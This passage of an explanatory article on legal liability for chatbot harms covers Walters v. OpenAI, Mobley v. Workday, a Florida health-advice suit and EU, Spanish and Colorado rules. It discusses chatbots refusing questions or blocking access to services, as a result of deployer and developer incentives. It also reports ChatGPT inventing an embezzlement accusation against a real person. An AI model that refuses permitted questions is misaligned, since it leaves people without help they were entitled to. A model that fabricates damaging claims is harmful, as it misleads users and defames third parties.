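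Moffatt and Inland Fireworks both believed a chatbot, and the main difference between their cases is who ran it. Air Canada offered its chatbot to customers and then refused to honor its answer. The commission had nothing to do with ChatGPT, so an extension would have made the regulator take responsibility for another company's mistake. Moffatt was also already on Air Canada's official website, while the fireworks company could have found the right address on the commission's website and knew how much money was at stake.

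The ruling does not clear OpenAI, which was not a party to the case. Inland Fireworks would have to bring a separate claim against it, and would then have to contend with OpenAI's terms of service. Under those terms, as the American think tank AEI points out, users should evaluate output for accuracy and not treat it as their only source of facts.

A user can also be answerable to somebody else for acting on a chatbot's advice. In July 2026 the New South Wales Supreme Court ruled on a dispute at Lanmar, a company whose directors had used ChatGPT when trying to remove a colleague. According to *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* (So, 2026), ChatGPT had treated the dispute as a matter of employment law, although the colleague was a director. The bad advice did not excuse the directors. The court found that there had been oppression under Australian company law, as Cole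 and Cooper (2026) explain in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*.

### What a warning is worth

OpenAI's warnings to users mattered more directly in *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American defamation case from 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it could not open documents. After he tried several more times, it made up a summary in which the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

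Walters sued, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and within an hour and a half he knew that this was one.
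- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it met the stricter standard for statements about public figures.
- He admitted that the output had done him no damage.

The first ground is a problem if courts apply it widely. ChatGPT's warnings are addressed to the user, but the person defamed is usually someone else, who never agreed to any terms. Riehl knew a lot about the lawsuit and was on the foundation's board, whereas a landlord who asked a chatbot about a would-be tenant might believe an invented eviction despite the warning. The law professor Eric Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if warnings alone are enough, there is no point in bringing such cases.

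Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a chatbot that it knew would make things up. The court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable however careful it was, so that it could not operate such a model at all. That last claim goes too far, because manufacturers in many industries pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless, and they stay in business by improving the product, buying insurance or raising prices. But Georgia's defamation law, which the court was applying, requires fault, and the court accepted unchallenged evidence from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Goldman warns that judging a market leader by industry practice largely lets it set its own standard.

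After the ruling, Walters's lawyer told reporters that they were considering their options, according to the ABA Journal. The decision was still a leading one a year later, when Tedone (2026) reviewed it in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*. She expects warnings to count for somewhat less as people come to trust chatbots more. She thinks a similar claim might fail in England for a different reason, because claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation, and a statement does hardly any if its only reader does not believe it. OpenAI would find it much harder to defend a claim over a false accusation that a newspaper or thousands of social media users had repeated.

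In a newer suit, the user did believe the chatbot. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026 (The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026)). He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He filed in a California state court (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who ask about their health (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026)).

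Winters still has to prove these allegations. His case avoids two of the weaknesses in Walters's, since he says that he relied on the answers and that they injured him. He would probably have to show that earlier treatment would have made a difference. OpenAI will probably point to its warnings, and a court would then have to decide how much weight to give a general notice about mistakes when the chatbot gave a sick man specific, confident advice.

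### Discrimination by software

Laws against discrimination are much older than chatbots, and most do not mention technology. They apply to an employer's decision whether a manager, a spreadsheet or a language model produced it. American law bans two kinds of discrimination at work. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating someone worse because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a method that rejects far more people from one group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. The adverse impact ratio is a common first piece of evidence of disparate impact.

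*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that supplies the software is answerable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday argued that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of their traditional job of choosing whom to reject. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency.

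In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who had used the platform since September 2020. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated, and both concern a product made for hiring. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot, the recruiter's employer is still answerable, but it is much less clear that the chatbot's developer is the employer's agent.

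Enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but a single applicant seldom has the data to show a pattern.

European data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to a person. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply when a recruiter follows a chatbot's ranking of applicants.

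The claimant who got a vaguer answer than her neighbour would find it harder to hold anyone responsible. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers public services as well as jobs, and it bans practices that put people of one race or nationality at a disadvantage without good reason. A chatbot that serves people badly when they write in a second language might break it. But she would first have to find out that others got better answers, and the office holds the records of those conversations. The Act also wouldn't help her if the chatbot gave her a worse answer because of signs of poor schooling.

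### Knowing it is a machine, and reaching a person

Several laws require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. California's, in force since 2019, applies only when someone uses a bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah's 2024 law requires many businesses to say they are using AI if a customer asks.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model will therefore often be the chatbot's provider.

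Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot helps them decide how far to trust its answers, but it doesn't help people who can't get what they need from the chatbot. The claimant who kept ending up on the office's home page already knew she was talking to a machine, so telling her so would not have helped.

Fewer laws give people a right to talk to a human, and most of them cover particular industries. Under EU rules that apply from 19 June 2026, consumers who are dealing with a chatbot when buying a financial service online can ask for a person before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a way to contact them that does not rely only on automated tools. In December 2025, Spain adopted a broader customer service law for large companies and for essential services such as energy and telephones. Customers can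 ask for a person, and companies must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

The Spanish law's three-minute limit matters because a right to speak to a person is of little use if nobody answers. The limit also makes it harder for a company to raise its containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person, by making callers wait until they give up. But companies have to pay for the staff, and they will pass some of that cost on to customers in higher prices. The law covers companies, so it would not help someone trying to reach a benefits office.

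### The rules for important decisions

The AI Act's stricter duties cover "high-risk" uses, which include choosing job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Providers will have to examine their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers will have to assign trained staff to oversee the system and tell people that it is in use. Someone harmed by a decision will be able to ask what part the system played in it.

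These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU gave companies more time because the technical standards they needed were late. In the meantime, applicants have to rely on older laws.

The list of high-risk uses also has gaps, such as choosing tenants for private flats. It probably doesn't cover a benefits chatbot that only explains the rules, because the chatbot does not decide who is eligible, even though someone given a wrong deadline can lose the benefit. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties, because it has put the system to a high-risk use. A small firm could take on these duties without realising it.

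Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Businesses objected to the cost. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect.

The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops the general duty of care and concentrates on disclosure. A deployer must tell people when software plays a material part in such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the software's role, and they can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. This helps an applicant whose file contains a mistake more than one whom a biased model ranked low on accurate data, because the explanation she receives will not show how the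 model treated other applicants.

### Which harms the law reaches

| Rule | False or incomplete answers | Blocked access | Unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes, if the user reasonably relied on the answer and lost money | Rarely | No |
| Defamation | Only if they damage someone's reputation | No | No |
| Equality law | No | Only if it affects a protected group more | Yes, for protected groups |
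| EU chatbot disclosure | Only as a warning | No | No |
| EU right to a human in financial services | Gives the user someone to ask | Yes | No |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Only within listed decisions | Only within listed decisions | Yes, within listed decisions |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Lets people correct data | Human review after a bad decision | Partly |

People have the least protection when a chatbot blocks their access to a service. If the chatbot only gives the claimant a useless reply, she has read nothing false and received no decision from it, and everyone else may be getting the same reply. Her best hope is probably to ask the office or a tribunal to accept a late appeal.

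This gap gives deployers a reason to make their chatbots refuse. Suppose 100 people ask about a deadline, and the chatbot would answer 95 correctly and 5 wrongly. If each wrong answer costs the deployer $500 in compensation, answering costs $2,500 and refusing costs nothing, because the 95 people who would have received a correct answer have no claim. Stricter liability for false answers could make access worse unless deployers must also offer another way to get the information.

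### Developer, deployer or user

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer about its deployer's own rules, that is usually the deployer. If 10,000 claimants each spend five minutes checking a deadline, they spend more than 800 hours in total, while the deployer could check the deadline on its own page in a few minutes. The deployer also chose to use a chatbot, saves money by doing so, and decides whether people can reach staff. But a small charity or town council may have no means of testing a language model, and could reasonably give up on a useful service if it had to pay for every mistake.

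**The developer** is better placed than deployers to prevent faults in the model itself, because only the developer can change the model's internals, and one improvement in training reaches every deployer. Deployers see little of how a model was trained, so they cannot easily correct a bias against dialect. But a developer does not know when a benefits office last changed its appeal rules. Heavy liability might also lead developers to train models that refuse medical and legal questions, which would hurt people who cannot afford a doctor or lawyer.

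The EU is about to place more of the cost on developers. Its new product liability directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate someone who lost money by missing a deadline. It also excludes information, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect in the software or only information.

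**The user** sometimes knows things that nobody else does. OpenAI could not tell that $80,000 worth of fireworks depended on one email address, and the company using the chatbot could have checked the address in a minute. Making users responsible also keeps general chatbots cheap and less likely to refuse questions. The case for it is much weaker when people have no reason to doubt an answer or no way to check it, and people in the experiments on trust were poor at spotting wrong answers. It is weakest for official services such as New York's MyCity chatbot, which people use to find out the rules.

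Responsibility can also be shared. Many courts reduce a claimant's damages if she was partly to blame. A deployer that compensates a customer can try to recover the money from its supplier if their contract allows it. Large companies can negotiate such contracts, but small ones mostly have to accept the developer's standard terms.

A public office can act before a court settles these questions. If its chatbot told people they had 60 days to appeal, and the law lets the office extend the deadline, it can accept every appeal that arrives from them within 60 days. The claimant's appeal of 20 April would then be on time, and she would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. The office would need to keep a record of what its chatbot told people, or accept a screenshot like the one Moffatt sent to Air Canada.
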